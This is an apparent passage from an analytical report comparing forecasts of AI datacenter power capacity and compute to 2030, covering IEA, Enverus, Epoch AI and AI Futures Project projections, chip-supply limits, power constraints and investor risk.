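| Europe 2031 | Power capacity for AI | 30 GW at the start of 2026 | 370 GW by 2031 | about 65% |
| Enverus | Annual output of AI chips | 1.2 GW in 2023 | 25 GW in 2030 | 54% |

These figures measure different things, but they still disagree when converted to annual electricity use. If datacenters use 60–80% of their capacity on average, 370 GW would consume about 1,900–2,600 TWh a year. That is two to almost three times what the IEA expects for all datacenters, including those that don't run AI.

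The IEA's figure for AI looks low. The chips sold in 2026 probably need about as much power as all earlier chips combined, so AI's power capacity could double within about a year. For capacity to only triple by the end of 2030, growth would then have to slow to about 11% a year from 2027. Electricity use lags behind capacity, however. The IEA found that the capacity of the newest AI datacenters more than tripled in 18 months, while electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025. The agency's forecast for all datacenters has held up so far, with growth of 17% in 2025.

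The IEA also published three alternative cases, which differ in how quickly people adopt AI, how much hardware and software improve, and how serious the energy bottlenecks are. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) gives their annual growth in datacenter capacity as 21% for Lift-Off, 6% for High Efficiency and 3% for Headwinds. Over five years, capacity would reach 2.6 times its starting level under Lift-Off but grow by only 16% under Headwinds.

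Efficiency is especially hard to forecast. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. A small error in either estimate greatly changes the projected total.

Europe 2031 gets a higher result because its main limit is the number of EUV lithography machines. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, based on Dylan Patel's estimate. These machines could make enough chips for 780–870 GW of AI capacity from 2026 onward if they made only AI chips, or 390–430 GW if half of their output went to AI. Its projection of 370 GW is just below the second range and requires growth to slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

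Much therefore depends on AI's share of these machines. Enverus estimates that AI chips used 20–25% of EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. Patel calculates that if AI used all the machines, they would produce 200 GW of new chips a year in 2030, so a 30% share would be 60 GW. That is more than twice Enverus's forecast of 25 GW (range 18–35 GW). Most of the gap would disappear if Enverus counts only the power used by the chips themselves, which is about half of a datacenter's total. Even then, its forecast implies that growth will slow sharply, since chips sold in 2026 would already need about 15 GW by that measure.

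An older supply model has done well so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e. Its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year implies a total of about 18 million at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's data show about 20 million sold. It implies 39 million at the end of November 2026, for which extrapolations from Epoch's data give about 50 million sold and 39 million running. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million before the end of 2027.

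Accuracy about 2026 is only weak evidence of accuracy about 2030, though. The AI Futures Project also projected 435 GW of AI capacity by 2030, but Europe 2031 reports that the group expects slower growth in its forthcoming work.

Forecasts for Europe depend heavily on definitions and on which projects developers finish. *Powering the Future of AI* compares three projections for all European datacenters, which now have 16 GW of capacity. The IEA expects 27 GW by 2030, the market analysts ICIS 30 GW and the consultancy McKinsey 35 GW. ICIS projects less capacity than McKinsey but generally higher electricity use, because it assumes datacenters run closer to full load. Europe 2031 expects Europe's AI capacity alone to grow by about 19 GW by 2031, the same growth McKinsey expects for datacenters of all kinds by 2030. But it assumes developers will complete most announced projects, while Uptime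 Institute expects them to build only about half of the giant campuses they propose.

Companies' plans are another guide to demand. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year and require the equivalent of more than four sites as large as Fairwater Wisconsin will be. Because the capacity can be spread across several sites, the total can grow this fast even if the largest site grows much more slowly.

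### What would bend the curve?

Growth could slow because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it. OpenAI's stock of compute is probably worth over $15 billion and has grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Companies want to see returns from one investment before they commit to a much larger one, so a delay to one project also delays the next. SynMax's finding that large sites take no longer to build than small ones is only weak evidence against this, because it covers only construction.

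Power is a more immediate limit on a single site. The IEA estimates that a datacenter with its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep running through breakdowns and sudden changes in load. A 9 GW campus would need about 12–15 GW of generators. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only about 15–27 GW to datacenters worldwide by 2030, so one or two such campuses would take most of it. Any others would have to rely on the grid.

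Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that growth in compute, investment and power can continue to 2030, but it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the growth might stop sooner. That risk has increased since the largest builders began spending more than their operations bring in. A loss of confidence would affect sites with chips already on order much less than sites companies haven't started, so it would mainly change the forecasts for 2029 and 2030.

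Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on frontier models the same day, but neither step directly restricts datacenter construction.

Growth could also speed up again if suppliers expand enough. The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, but thinks investment in chip factories and energy equipment could push demand after 2030 above its central projection.
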